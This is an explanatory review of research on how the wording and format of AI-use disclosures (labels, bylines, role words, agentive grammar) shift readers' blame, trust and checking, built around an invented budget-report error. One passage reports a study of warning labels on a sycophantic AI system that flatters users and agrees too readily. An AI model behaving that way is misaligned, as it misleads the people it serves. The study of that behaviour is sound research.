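# How the Wording of AI Disclosures Shifts Blame and Trust

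## What an AI disclosure says and how its effects are measured

An AI disclosure is any statement telling an audience that artificial intelligence was used to produce something. It may be a label on a video, a byline, a footnote or a line in an article's acknowledgements. Such statements have multiplied since fluent chatbots reached the public in late 2022. According to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a paper on disclosure in news production, TikTok marks videos "AI-generated", YouTube warns of "Altered or synthetic content", and Meta attaches an "AI Info" label that opens to show details. Open-source software projects often ask contributors to add a line such as "Co-Authored-By:" or "Assisted-By:" to their changes, according to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026). Researchers want to know how these phrases affect whom readers blame when the work turns out to be wrong,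 whether they believe it, and how carefully they check it.

In an invented case, an analyst at a charity gives a language model the year's spreadsheets and asks for a budget report. The model drafts the text and tables, and the analyst reads the draft, changes a few sentences and sends it to the board. One grant of $200,000 appears twice in the income table, so a shortfall looks like a surplus. The cover page might describe the report as made "with an AI tool", "with an AI assistant" or "by our AI employee", or as "coauthored with AI". Only the role word, the word for what the AI was, changes between these versions, while the facts stay the same.

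### What the board can learn from the cover page

A disclosure can convey four things: how much of the work the AI did, what kind of thing the AI is, who checked the result, and who is responsible for it. Most labels cover one of these and leave readers to guess the rest. "With an AI tool" identifies the AI as a tool, but a tool could have fixed the spelling or written every page. "By our AI employee" presents the AI as the doer, which suggests it did much of the work. "Coauthored with AI" suggests the same, and because human coauthors are responsible for what they sign, it also hints that the AI shares responsibility, which software cannot do. None of these phrases indicates whether anyone checked the result.

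*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) puts these matters on separate scales. One runs from text a person wrote alone to text from an automated multi-step process, another runs from no review to independent validation, and a third records who controlled the work. A passage can rank high on one scale and low on another. The label "AI-generated" fits an AI-written paragraph whether an expert checked every line or nobody looked at it. The scheme also has a limit, because a disclosure can record that a check took place without showing how good it was. In the budget report, the analyst read the whole draft, which would count as full human review, but still missed the duplicate.

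Some rules require more than a single word. One software project in the 2026 study of contribution guidelines makes contributors choose among three levels of AI involvement. Each level describes both the AI's share of the work and the human's, so "fully AI-generated" also means that the contributor reviewed and validated the code. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), which presents a form that helps academic authors write disclosures, requires the tool's name, the parts of the work it affected, the nature and extent of its help, and a statement that the authors keep full responsibility, but it has no separate item for checking the AI's output.

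People disclose much less than readers want. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, surveyed 109 computer scientists and examined 13,867 disclosure statements from papers at two large conferences, EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026. Of the researchers surveyed, 71% expected a disclosure to include the authors' acceptance of responsibility, and 62% expected some account of human oversight. Authors accepted responsibility in only 2% of the EMNLP statements and 23% of the ICLR ones. They overwhelmingly mentioned help with editing the text, a use that respondents thought rarely needed disclosing. The survey's volunteers probably already held views on the subject, so the 71% may be too high, but the gap is too wide for this bias to explain. Even a complete disclosure can be uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one that contained every detail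 respondents had asked for, repeated word for word in 95 unrelated ICLR submissions.

### Cause, blame, accountability and credit

If a board discovers a duplicated grant and asks who is responsible, the question is ambiguous. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, point out that researchers have used "responsibility" to mean causing an event, having a duty to prevent it, or being at fault. They call it "a hopelessly equivocal concept" and leave it out of their theory of blame.

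Causal responsibility is the least demanding of these meanings. Anything that helped bring about the outcome has it, and it carries no moral judgment. The language model caused the error in this sense, just as a broken spreadsheet formula might have.

Blame is a judgment that someone is at fault for a bad outcome. According to Malle and colleagues, people reach it in steps. They notice that something has violated a norm, decide that an agent caused it, and ask whether the agent did so on purpose. If so, they weigh the agent's reasons. If not, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the outcome and whether the agent could have. For example, an analyst might unintentionally mislead a board by passing on an error that software produced. People can still blame the analyst, because checking was part of the job and ten minutes with a calculator would have exposed the mistake. Malle and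 colleagues discuss a close parallel, in which people blame a pet owner whose loose dog bites a child. The steps also suggest why role words might matter, since calling the software an "employee" rather than a "tool" hints at a second agent with its own duties.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify what happened, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The analyst is accountable to the board in this sense, but the model is not, because it can generate an explanation on request but has no job or reputation to lose. People can still blame the model. *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, a study of blame and mind perception, notes that AI systems may become convenient targets because they escape the consequences that a blamed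 person faces.

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants, that covered eight senses of responsibility. Participants rated AI systems and humans about equally on cause, blame and liability (the duty to compensate those harmed). They gave humans clearly more of the responsibility that concerns the present and future, such as having the task, the authority or the obligation to protect a defendant's rights. A survey with the single question "who is responsible?" would not have separated these two results.

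Credit is recognition for a good outcome or for authorship, and people may assign it differently from blame. If the report had uncovered a $200,000 saving, the board might have praised only the analyst, but might still have blamed the "AI employee" for the duplicate. "Coauthored with AI" is literally about credit, but a reader can still take it to be about fault once an error turns up.

### Trust and scrutiny

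Trust can also mean more than one thing. A board member may trust the content, meaning that she believes the surplus is real; researchers often call this credibility. She may trust the person, meaning that she thinks the analyst is honest and competent. Scrutiny is separate from both. It is checking that others could observe, such as when she opens the spreadsheet, adds up the column and finds the grant listed twice. If she tells a researcher "I would be sceptical of this report", she is only reporting doubt, which takes little effort.

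Different measures of a disclosure's effects can move in different directions. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which detailed disclosures on news articles led readers to check sources more often but trust the news less, even though the same readers said they preferred the detail. In the paper's own small study, 15 people viewed images of a war alongside creators' accounts of how they had used AI. Viewers often approved of the disclosure without trusting what the image showed.

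Many experiments measure only one of the three effects. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) had 261 Japanese participants rate the writer of a text, then told them that some percentage of it was AI-generated or AI-edited and asked them to rate the writer again. Trust in the writer fell further as the percentage rose. One participant explained that it was unclear whether the writer had verified the information, which a percentage alone does not show. The ratings do not show whether participants stopped believing the text or would have caught a mistake in it. Lower trust can also be useful, since a board member who distrusts the incorrect budget report enough to check its figures can find the error.

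### Presence effects and wording effects

In the standard experiment, researchers take one piece of content, randomly assign people to groups, and change only the description each group sees. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the description. For the budget report, this design would need five groups, one for each of the four cover pages and one with no disclosure.

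Those five groups allow two comparisons. The presence effect is the difference between disclosing AI use and saying nothing, for example between "with an AI tool" and a blank cover. The wording effect is the difference between two disclosures that describe the same AI use in different words, such as "with an AI tool" and "by our AI employee". An organisation deciding whether to disclose needs to know the presence effect, but if a law or a journal already requires disclosure, it needs to know the wording effect. Experiments that vary a byline, or that present the same software as an "AI employee", provide evidence about the wording effect. Comparing the percentages that Nakano and colleagues used with each other measures neither effect, because a reader who sees 10% learns a different fact from a reader who sees 80%.

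Public arguments often treat evidence about other effects as evidence about wording. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that phrases such as "AI makes a decision" obscure the people who built and deployed the system. That may well be right, but much of the evidence it cites concerns product design, such as realistic voices and named personas. A finding about a chatbot's voice does not test the effect of a sentence in a statute. People make the same mistake when they cite a loss of trust after disclosure as a reason to write "assistant" instead of "tool". That loss is a presence effect, meaning that it comes from disclosing AI use at all, and it does not show whether one noun reduces trust more than another.

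The measured effect of a disclosure depends on which labels are compared. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports on 2,610 people who interacted with a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters and agrees too readily. They saw no label, a basic notice that the system was AI, or one of two more explicit warnings about sycophancy. The basic notice made no detectable difference to how people saw the system, while the explicit warnings lowered their trust in it. A study that tested only the basic notice would therefore have found no effect of labelling on perceptions. The difference between the labels can't be attributed to wording alone, because the explicit warnings also told people how the system behaved. Real labels often differ in both phrasing and information, and few experiments separate the two.

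The standard design cannot measure how AI affects the work itself. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) recommends using unlabelled text that AI has altered to measure AI's effect on a text, and labelled text to measure the effect of disclosure. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that experiments that keep the true source constant, usually by showing only human-made items, estimate only the effect of a label. It adds that most of these experiments rely on ratings people give afterwards, which cannot separate a change in what people perceive from a change in what they are willing to say. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) notes that it tested only one label format, and that phrasing and layout shape how people understand a label. A result for "AI-generated"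 therefore may not apply to "AI-assisted".

### Dividing blame and rating it

The way researchers ask about blame can create a shift or hide one. In a forced division, people split a fixed total between the parties, so more blame for one means less for the other. With separate ratings, they judge each party on its own scale. Suppose board members hold the following opinions about the duplicated grant, and anyone asked to divide 100 points does so in proportion to those opinions.

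| Cover page | Blame for analyst, rated 0–100 | Blame for AI, rated 0–100 | Analyst's share of 100 points | AI's share of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "with an AI tool" | 60 | 20 | 75 | 25 |
| "by our AI employee" | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

On the separate ratings, the analyst receives the same blame under either wording. On the forced division, the analyst's share drops by 25 points, and a headline could announce that calling software an employee leads people to excuse human mistakes. But the board members blame the analyst as much as before and only blame the other party more. A forced division can also hide a real change. If both ratings doubled, from 30 and 10 to 60 and 20, the division would stay at 75 to 25.

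Forced division is still useful because some real decisions divide a fixed sum, such as the cost of a repair, and because people filling in separate scales can blame everyone heavily without having to blame anyone less. Separate ratings are also not fully independent when both parties appear on the same page. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which studied blame and praise for authorities and their subordinates, always asked about both parties and cautions that people asked about only one might blame that one more.

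In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to imagine approving bank loans with a partner, either a colleague or an AI system. In the scenario, an audit then found that the team's lending was discriminatory. Participants used one slider from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between themselves and the partner. On average, they assigned themselves 47.81 when the partner was an AI and 40.81 when it was a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that working with AI makes people take more responsibility. But because the slider divides a fixed total, it would give the same numbers if people felt no more responsible with an AI than with a colleague and thought the AI less responsible than the colleague.

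Whether seven points is a large difference depends on how much the answers vary. Cohen's d divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread within the groups. Here the standard deviations were 33.18 and 23.56, which combine to about 28.8, and 7.00 divided by 28.8 gives a d of 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.24 means that a random person from the AI group would give a higher number than a random person from the colleague group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The explicit sycophancy warnings had even smaller effects, with a d of 0.16 to 0.18 for lower trust in the system's morals and 0.11 for lower trust in its performance. Differences of that size can be detected across thousands of readers, but a charity with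 a dozen board members would be unlikely to notice them.

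## How readers infer the AI's share of the work from a label

When a board member opens a budget report marked "with an AI assistant", the wording can affect her only if she notices it. She then has to guess from it how much of the work the software did and decide how far to believe the figures. If she takes "assistant" to mean a spelling checker, she will read the tables as the analyst's own work.

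### Noticing the label

Many readers do not notice or remember the label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 German adults one of three short texts about nutrition, all written by ChatGPT. For 383 of them, a note directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. Participants rated the text, drafted a WhatsApp message passing the information on to a friend, and were then asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it. Of those shown the note, 159 (41.5%) said yes, compared with 6.9% of those who were not. Only 135 of the 383 (35%) went on to name ChatGPT or AI. The abstract gives 41.5% as the share who noticed the source, but 35% is a better measure of how many readers learned from the note that AI wrote the text.

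Some of the others may have read the note and forgotten it while rating and writing, so more than 35% probably saw it. The 35% is a better estimate of how many could still use the information by the end of the task. The odds of correctly naming AI were about 14% higher for each extra year of schooling and about 15% higher for each extra correct answer on a nutrition quiz. Participants also rarely mentioned AI when they passed the content on to their friend. Of the 569 who wrote a usable message, 17 did, though the 569 include people whose text had no note.

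A label's average effect shrinks when many readers don't notice it. If 35% of readers take in a label and it lowers their ratings by 10 points, the average across all readers falls by only 3.5 points. This could be part of the reason König and colleagues found no reliable difference in average ratings between the two groups. Readers who recalled a source were somewhat less willing to share the text than those who had missed the note (3.34 against 3.83 on a seven-point scale), but their trust in it was not clearly lower. The two sets of readers also differed in education and knowledge, so the note may not explain the difference in willingness to share.

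Recall was also poor in a British experiment on pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. Many could not say afterwards where the picture had come from. Recall is better when researchers draw attention to the label. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, explained the source of a set of online comments at the start and then had each participant judge 32 of them. At the end, 415 of 505 participants (82%) correctly identified the source they had been given. Laboratory estimates of a word's effect therefore tend to describe readers who have seen the word, and a line on the cover of a budget report will usually get less attention.

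### Guessing what the AI did

In an early study of label wording, published in 2023, Epstein, Fang, Arechar and Rand surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China, according to Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* Each person received one of nine terms and judged whether it applied to each of 20 kinds of content. People most closely associated "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" with content that AI had made. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it, while "edited", "synthetic" and "not real" did not fit either category well. Some terms had different meanings across languages. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese associated it with automation.

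*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two later experiments that suggest the same thing. People rated labels that named AI as more helpful for understanding how an image had been made than labels about its truth. The "AI-Generated" label scored 0.65 standard deviations higher than "Misleading" on this measure. These ratings measure perceived helpfulness, so they do not show that anyone's understanding was correct.

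Both projects support putting "AI" in a label meant to reveal AI use, but they offer less evidence about how much AI use readers infer from it. Epstein and his colleagues described a process and asked people whether a word fitted it, whereas a reader of a label starts with the word and must infer the process. Someone might agree that "AI generated" fits both an article written entirely by a model and one where a journalist rewrote the model's first draft. For that person, the label would rule out some processes but leave both of these possible.

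Word order in a label can affect how readers divide the work between human and AI. Nahar and colleagues compared the labels "human with AI assistance" and "AI with human assistance" on the same comments and asked participants how they thought the comments had been written. In an exploratory analysis, participants took the first label to mean human ideas that AI had polished, and the second to mean AI ideas that a human had refined. People seem to treat whichever party comes first as the author and the other as the editor, even though neither label refers to ideas or polishing.

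News bylines usually name the human first and vary the noun that describes the AI's role. In *News bylines and perceived AI authorship*, Jia, Appelman and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 269 American adults one of five bylines on a lightly edited Associated Press story about the safety of the sweetener aspartame. One byline named only a staff writer, and another named only artificial intelligence. The other three named a staff writer and added that the work had involved an AI "tool", AI "assistance" or AI "collaboration".

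The same four researchers analysed readers' explanations of the bylines in a companion paper, *Who Wrote It?* Because both papers draw on the same experiment, neither independently confirms the other.

Readers interpreted the same label in very different ways. In *Readers struggle to understand AI’s role in news writing, study suggests*, an article for the science news site PsyPost, Dolan (2025) describes one reader who imagined a journalist typing in a few keywords while AI assembled text from the internet. Another thought AI had collected background information and the writer had then judged its accuracy. Others pictured a human writing most of the story and using AI to check facts or improve phrases. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved*, most participants believed that humans had contributed the most, whichever byline they saw.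 Many assumed human involvement even when the byline credited only AI.

People who saw the byline "written by staff writer", which didn't mention AI, still estimated that AI had done part of the work, and some suspected that the publisher had omitted a name to hide this. The missing name may have caused this more than the words "staff writer" did. None of the five bylines named a person, so the experiment can't show what readers would have inferred from an ordinary byline such as "by Maria Lopez".

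Participants with higher media literacy, meaning a better understanding of how news is produced, were more likely to think that AI had written most of the story. Those with lower media literacy more often credited a human or a joint effort. Prior attitudes towards AI made no significant difference. A newsroom that uses the word "assistance" to reassure readers may therefore have the most effect on those with lower media literacy.

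Neither the University of Kansas nor Dolan compares readers' estimates of the AI's share for "tool", "assistance" and "collaboration", or gives an average estimate for each byline. Their accounts support the claim that mentioning AI lowered credibility, which is a presence effect, but give no reason to prefer one of these nouns to another. The experiment was also too small for a null result to show that the choice of noun made no difference. Split evenly, 269 people make about 54 per byline, and a comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

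A more detailed disclosure leaves readers less to guess, though its design can still mislead them. *More Human or More AI?* reports a laboratory study in which 32 people read news articles that were either mostly human or mostly AI work, each with four different disclosures of who had done what. The disclosures were a paragraph of text, a row of person and robot icons, a timeline of editorial tasks that revealed details when the reader hovered over it, and a chatbot with set questions. People generally recognised which articles were mostly human and which were mostly AI.

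The format nevertheless shifted their estimates. On the mostly human articles, the row of icons multiplied the odds of an answer closer to "AI" by between 3.5 and 5, compared with each of the other formats. One participant said the icons suggested an equal split until you read the text underneath. The task timeline appeared to push judgments of the mostly AI articles towards the human side, but that evidence is weaker because the 95% confidence intervals for the odds ratios include 1 (no difference). Nine participants also didn't notice that they could hover over the timeline for details, so they had less information. With only 32 people and two underlying stories, the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain. The icon result is still a useful warning that a label's format can change readers' impression of the division of labour even when the division itself is the same.

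### From the guess to belief

Readers in the byline experiment estimated what percentage of the story AI had contributed. The higher their estimate, the less credible they found the story. Jia and colleagues explain this link through perceived humanness. On their account, readers who attribute more of a story to AI believe it less because it seems less like a human's work. Bien-Aimé, one of the researchers, described the decisive factor: "It was how much work they thought the human did."

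The correlation between high estimates of AI's share and low credibility does not show which came first. Jia and colleagues assigned the bylines at random, but readers arrived at their own percentages, and a reader who disliked the story might have blamed AI for it afterwards. According to Dolan, some readers did blame AI for writing they thought was poor, even when the byline credited a staff writer.

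To find out whether the guess itself changes belief, researchers have to control it, and Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, did so by defining the label. They showed about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain ten headlines, some written by AI. One group saw no labels. Another saw the AI headlines labelled as generated by artificial intelligence, with no explanation. Three more groups saw the same labels after reading a definition:

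- In the weak definition, a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- In the medium definition, a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
- In the strong definition, AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

Participants rated each headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, both on six-point scales. Without a definition, the label lowered the combined ratings by 0.10 points. With the strong definition, it lowered them by 0.08 points, a statistically indistinguishable amount. With the weak and medium definitions, it caused no detectable drop. Altay and Gilardi infer that readers who get no explanation assume something like the strong definition. Because they assigned the definitions at random, the experiment also shows that beliefs about AI's share affect ratings, which the byline correlation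 could not establish. However, the changes are small, and among Americans alone, only the weak definition led to ratings significantly different from those given without a definition.

Altay and Gilardi describe the assumption as full automation, which slightly overstates what people told them. They asked participants who had received no definition what "AI-generated" usually means. On a seven-point scale, agreement that AI wrote the whole article averaged 5.11, while agreement that AI selected the topic averaged 3.29, below the neutral midpoint of 4. People seem to picture a machine writing the whole article on a topic someone else chose. This is easier to reconcile with the byline experiment, where many readers assumed that a human had been involved in a story "by artificial intelligence", because a reader can believe both that a model wrote every sentence and that an editor assigned the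 topic.

Merle, Krueger and Schneider (2026) compared three labels that imply decreasing amounts of AI work: "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced". The 415 participants read a short item about a fashion trend, presented as either a Reuters story or a company blog post, with one of the labels beside the headline. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those with either of the other labels. On a seven-point scale, the message's credibility averaged 3.85 for "generated", 4.41 for "assisted" and 5.03 for "influenced". The label accounted for about 11% of the variation in these ratings after allowing for the other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.11). The 1.18-point gap between "generated" and "influenced" was about three quarters of the ratings' overall standard deviation,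 which is large for a one-word change. The credibility of the source (Reuters or the blog) did not differ detectably between labels.

The experiment's design helps explain the large gap. A footnote told readers what the terms meant, so the labels described different editorial practices, and Merle and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been judging those practices. They also excluded the 53 of the original 500 participants who could not recall their label, which removed some of the inattentive readers who normally dilute a label's effect. Because every participant saw some AI label, the experiment can't show whether "influenced" raised credibility above that of an unlabelled story or "generated" lowered it. The results are good evidence that readers respond to the amount of AI work a label conveys, but weaker evidence that an organisation could improve its credibility by replacing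 "generated" with "influenced" when the work is the same. If the text really was generated, that change would mislead readers.

Readers also care about what the AI's contribution replaces. When Nakano and colleagues told people what percentage of a text AI had produced, readers treated the AI as appropriate help in 183 of their comments, particularly when the percentage was low. One reader of a text with a 10% AI share said that knowing this had changed nothing. Another, told that AI had contributed 60%, praised the AI for making a better story. Readers given a percentage didn't have to guess how much AI had done, but they still had to decide whether the human had kept control of the text's message.

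### The same word under different labelling rules

A reader who wants to infer the AI's share from a label needs to know how common each kind of AI use is, and which kinds receive the label. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two. For a labelled item it gives:

P(fully generated | label) = P(label | fully generated) × P(fully generated) ÷ P(label)

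The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance that AI generated the whole item given that it carries a label, which is what the reader wants to know. The first term on the right is the chance that a fully generated item gets a label, and P(label) is the share of all items that carry a label.

Suppose a publisher puts out 100 items, of which AI lightly edited 60, drafted 30 jointly with a human, and fully generated 10. If the publisher labels every item, the probability that a labeled item is fully generated is 10%. If it labels only the fully generated items and half of the joint drafts, 25 items carry the label and the probability rises to 40%, or 10 out of 25. If it discloses light editing and half of the joint drafts but not full generation, the probability is zero.

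| What the publisher labels | Labelled items | Lightly edited | Jointly drafted | Fully generated | Chance that a labelled item is fully generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every use | 100 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 10% |
| Full generation and half of joint drafting | 25 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 40% |
| Light editing and half of joint drafting | 75 | 60 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

The label could read "AI-assisted" in all three rows. If AI does 10% of the work on a lightly edited item, 50% on a joint draft and 100% on a fully generated one, the average AI share of a labelled item is 31% in the first row, 70% in the second and 18% in the third. A reader who thinks the publisher labels everything, when it labels only heavy use, will expect an average AI share of 31% when it is actually 70%.

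Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* describes how Meta announced a "Made with AI" label for pictures created with AI tools, and how the label then appeared on photographs whose owners had used an AI feature for small changes such as extending a background. Users objected that the label punished them for insignificant edits, and Meta revised it. The phrase may have been a reasonable description of a wholly synthetic picture, but viewers who took it at face value would have overestimated the AI's part in many ordinary photographs with only minor edits.

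When people write their own disclosures, the rule depends on what they think is worth mentioning. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that people who judged short written scenarios considered disclosure more necessary when AI involvement was high, such as when the writer had used the AI's text directly. Writers who act on that view will produce something like the second row of the table. Readers in the study considered disclosure necessary more often than writers did. If readers assume that writers share their standards, they will expect labels on light uses that writers leave unlabeled, and so underestimate how much AI work a typical label represents. Computer scientists' disclosures seem closer to the third row, since Mohapatra and Pruthi found that they overwhelmingly mentioned help with editing. An "AI-assisted" note may therefore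 indicate heavy use in one setting and light use in another.

The labelling rule also determines what a missing label means. Of the 75 unlabelled items in the second row, 60 are lightly edited and 15 are jointly drafted, so a reader who knew the rule could be sure that none was fully generated. Real readers may not infer this. In an earlier experiment with nearly 2,000 Americans, Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels on some headlines did not detectably change ratings of the unlabelled ones. Participants had little to reason from, because the researchers had not told them how they chose which headlines to label. Social media companies often don't explain this either.

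The same arithmetic applies to the choice between role words. Suppose a newsroom publishes 30 jointly drafted stories and 60 lightly edited ones, so that one in three is a joint draft. If it writes "with AI collaboration" on 80% of the joint drafts and 20% of the lightly edited stories, the phrase appears on 24 joint drafts and 12 lightly edited stories. A reader who sees it can then infer a two in three chance of joint drafting. If the newsroom instead uses the phrase on half of each kind, it appears on 15 joint drafts and 30 lightly edited stories, and the chance stays at one in three. Readers may still react to the phrase in that case, but they can't use it to infer how the story was made.

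## How grammar and human-like description shift blame

An email explaining the duplicated grant to the board could say "the AI counted the grant twice", "the analyst counted the grant twice while using an AI" or "the grant appeared twice". All three could be true of the same mistake, but they have different grammatical subjects, and readers tend to assume that the subject of an active verb caused the event.

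Linguists argue that when a verb has both a subject and an object, as in "the boy broke the window", people assume by default that the subject caused the event, was aware of it and acted on purpose (Petersen and Almor, 2025, *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*). "The window broke" suggests none of this about the boy, although a reader may still suspect him. English also allows lifeless things to be the subject. Petersen and Almor contrast doctors who save lives by using an invented product, Scan AI, with a Scan AI that saves lives by helping doctors. In earlier experiments they cite, people assigned more responsibility to radon gas and to obesity when a text made these the agent. According to Malle and colleagues, people who assign blame look for a cause and an intention, so a sentence that suggests both could push blame towards its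 subject.

### The tablecloth fire

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story about a restaurant fire. A diner, Mrs. Smith, gets up to leave, her napkin lands on a candle, and the fire spreads to the tablecloth and the carpet. In one version "she toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled", but both use the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Students who read that she toppled the candle blamed her more than those who read that it toppled (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage ($935 against $689). Both differences are about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

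The larger payment might follow from the greater blame. To test this, Fausey and Boroditsky told another 179 students that an independent panel had already rated Mrs. Smith's blame as low, middling or high. The agentive version still raised the payment from $578 to $731. Students may have privately disagreed with the panel, so this doesn't fully separate punishment from blame, but it shows that an official finding of fault did not cancel the effect of the wording.

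A harder problem is that the two versions may convey different facts. "The candle toppled" leaves open whether Mrs. Smith touched it, so readers may have imagined different accidents. A third study addressed this by using an event nearly everyone knew, the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. The 589 participants read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore", and about two thirds of them also watched the video. They then divided 100% of the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake's share was 39% with the agentive wording and 30% without it, and the effect was not detectably smaller among people who had seen the event. Almost all of the difference went to chance, with no detectable increase in Jackson's share. By analogy, "the grant appeared twice" could make the error look like bad luck without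 shifting blame to anyone else.

The effect has held up in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant studies with a large American sample and got the original results. Croatian students reading in Croatian showed a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. An organisation that publishes in several languages therefore can't assume that a careful English sentence will work the same way in translation.

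Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether wording changes blame or only reflects it. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Cases with the phrase "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict 77% of the time, compared with 57% for "it burned". But witnesses and clerks may have chosen "burned it" because the defendant had clearly done so. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this suspicion by showing that people who watched an event and thought it was intentional were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs.

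These experiments show that people blame a person more when that person is the subject of the sentence than when the sentence has no agent. They don't show what happens when the subject is an AI. Fausey and Boroditsky also point out that they did not compare active with passive sentences, so their results are of little help in judging a passive disclosure such as "this report was generated with AI".

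### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

Petersen and Almor ran the missing test. Their participants read about Health A.I., a company whose language model, "Dr. A.I.", gives medical advice. It recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold, and several people who follow the advice are hospitalized, and one dies. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. tries to give accurate advice based on what it knows about users, and it "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company created the model to give advice based on the company's data, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Both versions end with families preparing to sue the company.

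The researchers recruited 157 people from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina. They dropped 35 who had not finished or could not recall the story's main points, leaving 122. These students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on separate scales from 1 to 100, and then rated their own experience with AI.

| Party rated | Agentive version, mean (median) | Instrument version, mean (median) |
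|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.89 (50) | 49.14 (50) |
| The company | 72.07 (72) | 69.29 (71) |
| The patients | 42.82 (41) | 42.09 (47) |

Petersen and Almor conclude that agentive wording led students with little AI experience to hold the AI more responsible and led all the students to hold the company less responsible. The table shows neither effect. The AI's average responsibility rating differed by less than one point on a 100-point scale between the two wordings, and the company's was nearly three points higher under agentive wording.

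Petersen and Almor acknowledge that the means hardly differ, but argue that means are a poor guide here because the answers were far from a bell curve. Ratings of the AI clustered at 0, 50 and 100, as though some students thought software could not be responsible for anything and others held it fully responsible. The researchers therefore used an ordinal model, which estimates the odds that a rating falls above each point on the scale and relies only on the order of the answers. That is a sensible choice for such data, but the medians in the table also depend only on order, and for the AI and the company they are almost identical too.

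The effect of wording on how much responsibility students assigned to the AI depended on their experience (p = 0.032). Less experienced students assigned the AI more responsibility in the agentive version, while more experienced students tended to assign it less, a difference that an overall average can hide. Petersen and Almor suggest that people who don't know how AI works rely on the way the sentence portrays it, whereas people with some experience already have their own understanding. They cite earlier robot research that fits this explanation. Factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when they read that "Paul" waited patiently during the lunch break than when they read that "UR-5" was in idle mode, but a later study with technology students did not find this effect.

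The company result is harder to accept. Petersen and Almor report that agentive wording lowered the company's rated responsibility at every level of experience, and more so among experienced students. In a model of this kind, one coefficient gives the effect of the wording at a reference level of experience, and another gives the change in that effect as experience rises. If the reduction grew with experience, both would have the same sign. The reported values have opposite signs (z = −2.01 for the wording and 2.42 for the interaction), which implies that the effect weakens or reverses as experience rises. Perhaps agentive wording raised the company's rating among the least experienced students and lowered it among the others. That would fit the raw means but contradict the conclusion that the wording reduces the company's responsibility in the judgment of all students. Other researchers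 could check this using the data Petersen and Almor have made public.

Even without this puzzle, the evidence is thin. The p-values are close to the 0.05 threshold, and the researchers chose between several possible models before testing, which tends to make such values look stronger than they are. The "experienced" students had little experience, since the median self-rating was 10 out of 100. The versions also differ in content as well as grammar, since only the agentive one calls the recommendation an error and only the instrument one traces the advice to the company's data.

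The experiment can't rule out a real effect either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the AI's rating, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from about −12 to +13 points. The data do clearly show that people disagree about AI for reasons unrelated to wording. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI an average rating of 59.64, and the most experienced quarter gave it 33.83.

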